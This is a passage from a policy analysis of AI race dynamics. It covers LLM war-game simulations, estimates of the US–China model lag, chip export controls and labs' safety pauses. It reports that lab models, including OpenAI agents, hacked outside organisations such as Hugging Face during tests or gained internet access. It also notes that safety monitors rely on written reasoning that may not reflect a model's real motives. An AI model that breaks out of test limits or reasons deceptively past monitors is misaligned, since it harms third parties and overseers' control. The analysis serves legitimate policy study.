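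Allowing messages reduced attacks from 51 to 33, but the whole reduction came in the first round, before players could read any messages. The models' behaviour must have changed because they could communicate later or because the instructions mentioned it. Chupilkin argues that messages helped players build trust. Messages may have helped maintain existing peace, but they can't explain why more of these games began peacefully.

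The models also behaved very differently from one another. Across all four versions, GPT-5's games ended in an attack 96% of the time and Sonnet's 33%. In the basic version, Sonnet never attacked. A government that asked only one model for advice would get an answer that depended heavily on which model it chose, and perhaps little on its own situation.

### How much the wording matters

Small changes in how people use a model can make it less aggressive. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) simulated eight nations over 14 days with a small open-weight model from the French company Mistral. They scored every action for how much it escalated the conflict. Asking the model to think privately about de-escalation before acting cut the average score by 57% and eliminated nuclear attacks, which had already been rare. Lowering the model's temperature,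 a setting that controls how random its answers are, cut the score by up to 48%. Adding a short summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8%.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security work are premature. One small model is limited evidence for that conclusion, and they did not measure whether the simulated nations achieved any of their other goals. If fewer than 50 words can more than halve escalation, an official in a hurry could also make a model escalate more without noticing. The sensible precaution is to test the same question with several wordings and models, with and without a deadline, before relying on the answer.

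The simulations are poor evidence about human governments, partly because of this sensitivity and partly because a model has no country to lose. A model's reasoning may also repeat the books it learned from, as when it cites backward induction, the standard textbook solution to this kind of game. Chupilkin says the results are not direct evidence of how states would behave.

Payne describes a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models responded to a U.S.–China crisis scenario significantly more aggressively than national security experts did. Payne's models used nuclear weapons in most of their games, although no government has used one in war since 1945.

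### Comparing the results with theory

People and AI models responded to their rivals in some of the ways that theory predicts. Volunteers tended to answer an Unsafe move with one of their own, much as each firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model keeps pacing only while the other does. Adding a third player made attacks more common among the language models, just as adding teams usually raises the risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model. RAND's participants disagreed about how bad it would be to lose and how bad a catastrophe would be. In Roussel and colleagues' model, these quantities determine whether a state should pause.

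The language models' behaviour when they knew which round was last also fits standard theory, and it suggests a problem with agreements that have a fixed end date. A pause of set length, such as the 36 months in Gan's simulation, gives each side a reason to prepare for the final month, and then to prepare before the other does. Human negotiators may do this less persistently than GPT-5. They could also avoid the problem by tying the end of a pause to progress in safety.

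Fernández Domingos and Han calculated how players should behave if they could choose only among four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, or copying the rival's last move after either a Safe or an Unsafe start. With a maximum risk of 90%, the only stable choice is to start Safe and then copy, so two such players would never make an Unsafe move. The volunteers, however, played Unsafe 56% of the time. Perhaps they didn't do the calculation, or perhaps they did and noticed that one well-timed Unsafe move, which none of the four strategies allows, could win the whole prize at a small risk.

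If the second explanation is right, a government can't rely on fear of catastrophe alone to restrain its rival. A state can believe that an all-out race would probably be fatal and still take the next shortcut if each one adds only a little danger.

The volunteers and the language models played without inspectors, penalties for cheating or a common rule, so their games can't test the futility claim. Fernández Domingos and Han propose adding monitoring, liability and coordinated slowdowns to later versions of their race.

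## Measurements of the American lead

The size of the American lead limits how much time the United States can spend on safety without an agreement. Amodei warns that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects "will pull ahead". In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes this passage and asks how large a lead would be enough. People in Washington told Qian that stricter controls on China would make them more comfortable with pacing, but none had a clear answer to that question.

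In September 2026, President Trump said the American lead was a year to eighteen months. Most published measurements are between three and eight months. With an eighteen-month lead, the United States could pause development for a year and still be ahead when it resumed. By Gan's formula, China would close a three-month lead within about eight months of the pause starting, even if 90% of its progress had previously come from American work.

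### Months behind on benchmarks

The usual way to measure the lead is to give models from both countries the same benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, and find when an American model first reached the best Chinese score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368 points, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best open-weight score, 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, so Kimi was about three months behind.

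A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better, so the American lead tends to be smallest on the day of a major Chinese release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that a lead of six to twelve months might have collapsed.

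The American government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found a longer lag, placing the model about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). It used a method from school examinations, in which each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(θ − δ))). Fitting these numbers to test results places every model on one scale, where an extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 12.5 times DeepSeek's. If DeepSeek's model has a 20% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have about a 76% chance.

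Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index, on which every frontier model since 2023 has been American. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports another estimate, from a study by Britain's AI Security Institute, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* cites a more recent comparison by Epoch AI.

| Source | Models compared | Lag |
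|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the best closed models, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| NDTV | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and closed frontier models | 4–7 months |
| Tom's Hardware | GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
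| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading American models, April 2026 | 8 months |

Most of these rows compare open-weight models with closed ones. This comparison measures the American lead only while the best Chinese model has open weights, and Alibaba keeps its largest Qwen 4 model closed. Some open-weight models are also American, such as Amazon's Ergo, which was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure.

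### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek picked for its technical report, V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI, which chose its benchmarks before seeing any results, found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% in one mathematics contest, but in a cybersecurity test V4 Pro scored 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%. On a private test of converting software between programming languages, the scores were 44% and 78%.

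Private tests, whose questions are kept secret, generally show a larger gap than public ones. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds open models eight to ten months behind on private tests and four to six months behind on public ones. Developers can tune a model for a public test, deliberately or not, and its questions may turn up in the training data. Private tests are therefore probably the better guide to how a model would do on unfamiliar work.

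The size of the lead also depends on which skill is measured. Kimi K3 reached the top of a well-known coding leaderboard within hours of its launch in July, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the newest frontier models at cyberattack tasks. The lead would therefore look longer to a government that mainly fears cyberattacks than to one that mainly wants good software.

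Other reports, which measure the gap in percent, say it has nearly disappeared. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says the gap between the best American and Chinese models has closed "almost completely". The best American model was 2.7% ahead in March, according to Business Today (2026). Inc. Russia (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence analysts put the gap at about 15% early in the year, 9% in May and 3% by the autumn. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, calls 3% the lowest on record.

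These percentages can't be converted into months without knowing how quickly scores rise, and they shrink as models approach a perfect score. On a test of graduate-level science, CAISI scored GPT-5.5 at 96% and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 90%, a gap of only six points, though DeepSeek's model made two and a half times as many mistakes. The percentages can also vary widely between indexes from the same testing company. Kimi K3.1 Pro trails Claude Fable 5.2 by 8% on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index and by 28% on its Intelligence Index, where the scores are 47 and 65. The company recently added tests to the Intelligence Index, and Chinese models do slightly worse on them.

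When the frontier starts rising faster, a lead measured in months can shrink while the difference in capability stays the same or grows. In 2026 the average gap between open and closed models on Epoch AI's index was 8 points. Epoch AI estimates that the American frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, an 8-point gap should equal a lag of about seven months, but the measured lag was four. The most likely explanation is that the frontier has been rising faster than its earlier trend. This effect may partly explain why CAISI shows a widening gap and Artificial Analysis a fairly steady one. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out this conflict and suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda, but the agency's estimate of eight months is close to Epoch AI's long-run average of seven.

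None of these methods covers models that companies have not released. Suppose an American company keeps a model private for four months and a Chinese company keeps an equally good one private for one month. If the Chinese release comes three months after the American one, the real lead is six months. President Trump's estimate could be right if American companies hold their models back for much longer than Chinese companies do. They would have to hold them back nine months longer to reconcile his lower figure of twelve months with Raschka's three. Nobody outside the companies and governments can check this, so three to eight months is best read as the lead in released models.

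### Computing power and money

The American lead looks far larger when measured by computing power. The Decoder reports an analysis, cited by Anthropic, in which the total computing power of chips from China's Huawei is 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. This comparison leaves out the Nvidia chips that Chinese developers buy, rent in other countries or smuggle in. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia.

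Anthropic calls computing power the most important ingredient of frontier models, though it competes with Chinese developers for customers and has an interest in keeping chips from them. A large advantage in chips does not necessarily produce an equally large lead. If research speed grows with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes, a developer with a twentieth of its rival's computing power would do research at about 22% of its rival's speed, even without copying the rival's work.

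The gap in spending is also wide, and it is even harder to express as a lead in time. Caixin Global (2026), summarising the Stanford report, reports $285.9 billion of private AI investment in the United States, and 50 American models to China's 30. But private investment figures leave out Chinese state subsidies, and a dollar buys more research in China, where Qian estimates that AI researchers earn roughly an eighth of what they would in the United States.

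China leads in some inputs. It generates about twice as much electricity as the United States and has a large supply of science graduates. Qian argues that neither would matter much during an American slowdown, because extra power is no use without advanced chips, and because researchers mostly stay where the chips are. Of 100 leading Chinese-born researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

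### How capability crosses the border

China can stay only months behind with so much less computing power partly because it doesn't have to discover everything itself. Researchers in each country read the other's papers, and anyone can build on an open-weight model. Americans also draw on Chinese work. Caixin Global credits China with 41% of the most important AI papers, and The Decoder notes that the American maker of the coding tool Cursor built its own model on a Chinese one.

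Distillation is the most disputed channel. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* carries a Reuters investigation from November 2026, based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University took about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to train a model from Alibaba. Distillation appeals to teams short of chips because they pay for a hard answer once and can train on it many times.

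On 8 September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of aggressive and malicious distillation of American models. American officials had raised the complaint in July at a meeting in Chengdu, where Chinese officials called distillation a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitment. Distillation itself isn't illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models.

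It is uncertain how much of China's progress distillation explains. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason for the narrower gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The documents show that the practice is widespread, but the projects Reuters describes mostly trained smaller models for practical jobs, and the investigation found that distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do.

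Changes in the gap as copying gets harder may provide better evidence. Anthropic strengthened its defences in October, and Tom's Hardware relays a report that DeepSeek is struggling now that American companies hide more of their models' reasoning. According to the article, the gap is expected to grow to as much as nine months. However, Washington has also tightened its chip controls over the same period, so a wider gap would not show which measure had caused it.

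If distillation is the main cause of the narrow gap, as some officials say, Chinese labs would make less progress during an American pause because they would have little new to copy.

### Export controls

A US rule of 13 January 2026 made it easier to get a licence to sell chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 to China (Mayer Brown, *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem*, 2026). But in May, the Commerce Department reminded exporters that sales to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies had needed a licence since 2023 (Quartz, 2026). Chinese companies could still rent time on advanced chips in someone else's data centre.

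The rule that the department issued on 16 November is meant to close that route. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give a company headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also covers chips already installed abroad if the data centre later starts serving such customers.

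Seven hundred and fifty chips are plenty for small experiments but far too few to train a frontier model, which Barnett estimates may take 10,000 or more. Because the rule adds up the computing power of linked data centres, a Chinese developer could not easily combine many small rentals into a large training run, but it could perhaps keep testing ideas at several unconnected sites.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates and notes new limits on who may design advanced chips for manufacture abroad. Officials will judge applications to supply the restricted data centres case by case, as The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) explains, so the effect depends on how many they approve.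 Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule almost certainly did not affect the models that people were comparing in December.

There are some signs that such controls widen the lead. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor that Washington can control. Tom's Hardware cites reports that Z.ai has delayed models for lack of chips and that data centres in Asia now have capacity they cannot rent out. Huawei's replacement chips are also much weaker than Nvidia's. Its upcoming Ascend 950DT performs 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, while Nvidia gives 50 quadrillion for its Rubin chip.

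There is also evidence of substitution. In September, DeepSeek announced it was working with Huawei on software for Ascend chips, and published the code so that others could use it. DeepSeek also says that, for part of its work, its V4.1 Flash model needs a quarter as much high-bandwidth memory as the previous generation. DW (2026) describes Chinese companies responding to the controls by building many open models on technology that is "good enough".

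So far, substitution has succeeded more in software than in chips. Chinese developers have learned to do more with each chip, but if Huawei falls from 4% to 2% of Nvidia's computing power, China's own supply is falling further behind even as demand for it grows. Washington first cut off the most powerful chips in October 2022, but the British institute found that China's lag shrank from six to ten months for most of 2025 to four to seven months in 2026. This doesn't prove the controls useless, because China might have caught up completely without them, and smuggling and rented chips weakened them throughout. But it suggests that a policy of extending the lead first and pacing afterwards could involve a long wait.

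### Whether Beijing wants the same thing

A lead matters most if both countries have the same goal. The government documents that Reuters reviewed are consistent with CSIS's view that China is more interested in using AI in factories and consumer products than in advancing the frontier. In January 2026, eight Chinese agencies published a joint policy on AI in manufacturing that supports training, fine-tuning and distilling models for industrial use. Shanghai and Shenzhen encourage techniques that need less computing power. The apparent aim is to use small, cheap models across the economy.

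Several Chinese companies have said they want much more than that. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's goal was AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a beginning and the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. The Decoder reports that Chinese developers, like OpenAI and Anthropic, say their models already speed up their own research, the process many people expect to lead to superhuman AI.

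These two sets of evidence are compatible, because one is mostly about the state and the other about companies, but neither is conclusive. Founders have reasons to announce grand goals to investors and recruits, and Qian warns that Americans often mistake Chinese plans for achievements. A modest industrial policy may reflect a shortage of chips more than a lack of interest, since a government that wanted superintelligence but couldn't get enough computing power might promote small models, at least for a time. Beijing's use of a large new supply of chips would be better evidence of its goals than its current publications are.

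Whether Beijing cares about being first matters more for diplomacy than for how long the United States could pause alone. If Beijing cares little, it gives up less by agreeing to a limit at the frontier and is more likely to accept an American offer. But a Chinese company that builds a strong general-purpose model to sell to factories closes the gap just as quickly as one that builds the same model in pursuit of superintelligence.

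## How AI companies have treated safety under competition

How much of the American lead to give up for safety is mostly up to companies. Their conduct is therefore a test of the collapse claim, which implies that a developer under pressure either stops investing in safety or stops competing. The claim is hard to test because developers publish very little about how much they invest in safety.

### What developers spend

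Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks, but he doesn't say what fraction. Gan had to assume a figure (5%) for the share of computing power that companies put into safety. Even a published share would be hard to interpret because some work serves both safety and the product. Two companies doing the same work could honestly report very different numbers.

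The best-known figure is still the 20% of its computing power that OpenAI promised its alignment team in July 2023, for use over four years. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it excluded computing power OpenAI acquired later. If a company's computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a fifth of its 2023 stock is about 0.3% of its stock three years later.

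OpenAI now runs automated monitors over its riskiest training and testing. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the monitors add roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models they watch. OpenAI will not bill customers for this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The estimate doesn't show what share of OpenAI's total computing power goes to safety. If the monitored models used a quarter of that total, for instance, the monitors would add only 5% to it.

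Outside groups rate companies on their conduct rather than their spending. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of experts grades companies on public evidence and their answers to a questionnaire. In December 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C or C+, while xAI, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai got grades in the D range. The three companies with the best grades also had the most capable models, which counts somewhat against the idea that companies fall behind if they spend on safety. But the index rewards companies for publishing their practices, and a rich company can more easily afford both good models and a large safety staff.

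### Competitors in company policy

Frontier developers usually publish a policy on which capabilities they consider dangerous and what they will do when a model has them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 requires sufficient safeguards before the release of a model with "High" capability, and also during development if the model has "Critical" capability.

The framework also makes an exception for competition. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI said, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

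OpenAI included the last condition to avoid a race to the bottom. But staying ahead of the least careful developer is a low standard if that developer takes no care. A Chinese open-weight release could also trigger the clause, because anyone who runs a model on their own computers can remove its safeguards.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once had a similar exception. In February 2026 the company went further and dropped its promise not to train more capable models unless adequate safeguards were ready. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The new policy still provides for delay, but mainly when Anthropic leads the field and considers the risk of catastrophe significant. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of some measures may depend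 on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

These clauses are good evidence for the underinvestment claim, since three leading companies have written that their precautions depend partly on their rivals'. They are much weaker evidence of collapse, because a company unable to invest in safety at all would be unlikely to attach four conditions to reducing it.

The policies were also a poor guide to what companies did later in 2026. Anthropic first pledged to slow down only if every rival did the same, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. But in November, the company delayed a model without waiting for its rivals.

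### OpenAI's pauses

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that an upcoming model, Astra, might have Critical capability in cyberattacks.

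On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts at tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that it was moving safety and alignment work into the secured environments first.

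Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes OpenAI's new alarm procedure. Monitors should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and staff must then pause the run unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitors rely partly on a model's written reasoning, but researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have found that this reasoning does not always reflect the real reasons for its behavior. OpenAI says it designed its training to reduce that problem.

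OpenAI kept its largest run on hold even after Anthropic, its main rival, declined to follow, saying that it had no need to slow down. This suggests that competition does not make safety investment impossible. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. On 28 September it also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its researchers' safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

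OpenAI had unusually strong reasons to stop. It had just caused a public accident, and another would have threatened its business as well as other people's computers. The pauses show that a leading company can accept weeks of delay when continuing would also hurt its business, but they provide little evidence about whether it would do so to prevent a danger that customers and courts hadn't noticed yet.

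KTVU's list of incidents suggests that precautions before the summer were too weak across the industry. Between 21 July and 18 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their models had hacked outside organisations during tests. Anthropic found three cases after reviewing 141,000 test runs, and Google disclosed its cases only after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*. Competition may have caused this neglect, but the four companies could also have made the same mistake because the danger was new.

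Some insiders thought the neglect was deliberate. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September and wrote in a post that "neither company is acting responsibly" (reproduced in Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*).

### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic has held back models since at least February 2025, when its safety staff warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help someone make biological weapons. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025) reports that competitors were preparing their own releases at the time and that Anthropic was closing a funding round that valued it at more than $61 billion. Amodei called the delay "painful", but he ordered more tests, which took almost a week and showed that the model was less dangerous than feared.

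Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result.

On 30 November he announced three further steps:

- Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. It will wait longer if its safety work isn't ready.
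- It paused the general release of new frontier models while it improves its filters against misuse.
- For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt.

According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic is using the six-week pause to move technical staff to safety, security and alignment work, and to set up computing systems that better protect its models from theft. Because no incident prompted the pause, it is better evidence against the collapse claim than OpenAI's pauses are.

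Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, but the rise does not show that investors reward companies for slowing down. Tech Trenches points out that the index provider MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at the close of the same day, which forced index funds to buy it. Part of the news was also old, because Anthropic's share prospectus had disclosed in October that the company had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month.

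A more serious objection from Tech Trenches is that nobody outside the company can check the delay. Anthropic chose the original date, chooses the new one and decides when its safety work is good enough. The prospectus provides some reassurance, since a false statement in it carries legal risk. But a rival would want better evidence before slowing down in return, for the reasons about hidden capabilities that Fudenberg and Koh draw from their model.

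The delay also came as Anthropic's progress was accelerating. METR estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with help from AI. At that rate, a six-week delay loses as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have in 2025, and a company can make a real sacrifice for safety while still moving much faster than before.

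### How much time the delays buy

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the rest of the company's research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model behind this estimate slightly understates the postponement.

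The 14-day rule does more if Anthropic keeps it up. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the rule through the AI Futures Project's model, along with the longer wait that Amodei wants Congress to impose on every frontier company:

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated postponement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
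| 14-day wait for every new model | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

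The waits add up to less delay than one might expect because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. These estimates come from one group's model of how AI speeds up its own development, and Lifland stresses that they are highly uncertain.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) reacts to the 14 days with despair. He had compared Amodei's first essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading the second essay, he thought he should have written 85 km/h instead of 50.

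Two to three days is a small gain for six weeks if postponement is the only aim. But most of the benefit, if there is one, should come from the reassigned staff's work and from models that are harder to steal. Nobody has published an estimate of that benefit, which is needed to judge whether the delay was worthwhile.

### Withholding a discovery

Rival companies can also exercise restraint together. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly disclosed that their researchers, working separately with unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the American government, restricted access to the findings and withheld the methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

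The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics. Both companies are rushing to move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

Neither company published its discoveries first to show off its model, as either might have if competition had left no room for safety. But withholding publication was a smaller sacrifice than delaying training would have been. Each company gave up some publicity but no capability, and because both had made similar discoveries, staying silent gave neither an advantage.

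The joint statement notes that "American labs are not the only research labs". Here foreign competition is a reason to spend on safety faster. Two companies found such weaknesses independently within months, so a third could too. Secrecy protects the public only until that happens, and more secrecy can't delay it, but the companies can use the time they have to make repairs.

### Amodei's argument about China

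Amodei has written more fully than any other American chief executive about how far a company can slow down while China keeps going. In the first of his essays, he explains why he doesn't want American companies to slow down by more than their lead over China. If Chinese projects pulled ahead, he argues, they would run the alignment risks that he believes American companies are guarding against. Even if they avoided those risks, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones (quoted in Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*).

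He therefore wants to widen the lead first. According to Kumari, he thinks his proposed controls on chips and model theft could do this over the next three to five years. The Indian Express reports that he also expects a wider lead to leave more room to negotiate limits later.

Any agreement with Beijing would need strong verification, or be narrow enough that cheating would not bring a decisive military advantage. Amodei would start with testing models before release and banning a few dangerous uses, such as help with biological weapons. A global standards body and a speed limit on AI that improves itself could follow. He considers a broad limit on the pace of development much harder, because the temptation to cheat could be enormous.

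The timetable is hard to reconcile with the danger he describes. In the same essay, he worries that a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months. A lead that takes three to five years to build would come long after the period when he most wants to slow down.

In the second essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". But he now spends less time on the limits that China imposes. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei briefly answers the objection about China by saying that the United States has other ways to hold China back and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

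That may well be true of the precautions he proposes. Lifland estimates that a 60–90-day wait would set American companies back at most about five months by the time AI can do nearly all white-collar work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind, and 13 to 14 if it couldn't follow American developers closely. It concludes that limits on American companies' computing power or use of AI in research would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. Delaying the release of finished models might not shrink the lead at all, since Chinese developers would have to wait longer for new models to learn from.

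Lifland and Amodei disagree about how much time safety needs. If a few months of careful work are enough, the United States can take them alone. Lifland thinks making the risk very low will take many years, far longer than the U.S. lead, and so probably requires an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that Washington is serious, and resume only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race anyway.

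### Replies to the essays

Amodei's competitors were friendlier to the first essay than either government was. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported it, and that Altman said OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which, according to Fudenberg and Koh, urged the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would need. By the end of September, six American companies had signed the White House Accord on safety controls and audits.

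Altman's promise fits Amodei's idea of a "race to the top", in which one company's good practice spreads to others. But granting access to evaluators would set a company back much less than slowing down, and none of these endorsements committed a company to a particular speed.

President Trump called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. Beijing also objected. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reports that Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and that the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Both criticized the plan to contain China more than the idea of pacing, and the ministry said that all parties should work together on AI. Beijing has therefore not clearly refused a mutual slowdown,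 though it has not supported one that comes with a plan to keep China behind.

Another group of critics distrusts Anthropic's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom but doubts that the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares. Others worry that government limits would mainly protect the profits of established companies. These concerns are a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to write the rules, but they give little reason to expect the rules to fail, because a leading company that profits from pacing has an incentive to keep doing it.

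Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the military argument vague about which capabilities matter and how large a lead must be to matter. He also thinks Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control while assuming, when he discusses China, that the same AI would obey the Chinese state. Amodei could reply that he fears both outcomes and doesn't know which would happen. It is harder to answer Bauschard's other warning, that Beijing might expect an overwhelming American lead to end its chance to act, and so move against Taiwan or American AI projects first.

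### Domestic and foreign rivals

These companies face competition from each other and from China, and the two affect different decisions. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay uses up almost half of a three-month lead over OpenAI, but only about a quarter of a six-month lead over China, or an eighth of a twelve-month lead.

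The companies' own explanations fit this arithmetic. When Anthropic delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the pressure came from other companies' launches and a funding round. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". OpenAI's August announcement does not mention China or any rival. Executives mention China mostly when they explain why they won't stop altogether or what the government should do about exports.

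This evidence is only suggestive, because executives may have reasons for leaving things out of announcements. But if what it suggests is right, competition among American companies is the main obstacle to delays of weeks, and China becomes the main obstacle only as delays approach the length of the American lead. A common rule for American companies could then remove much of the pressure against short delays without China's agreement. Gan's finding that one company's restraint achieves far less than a common rule supports this.

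### Safety at Chinese developers

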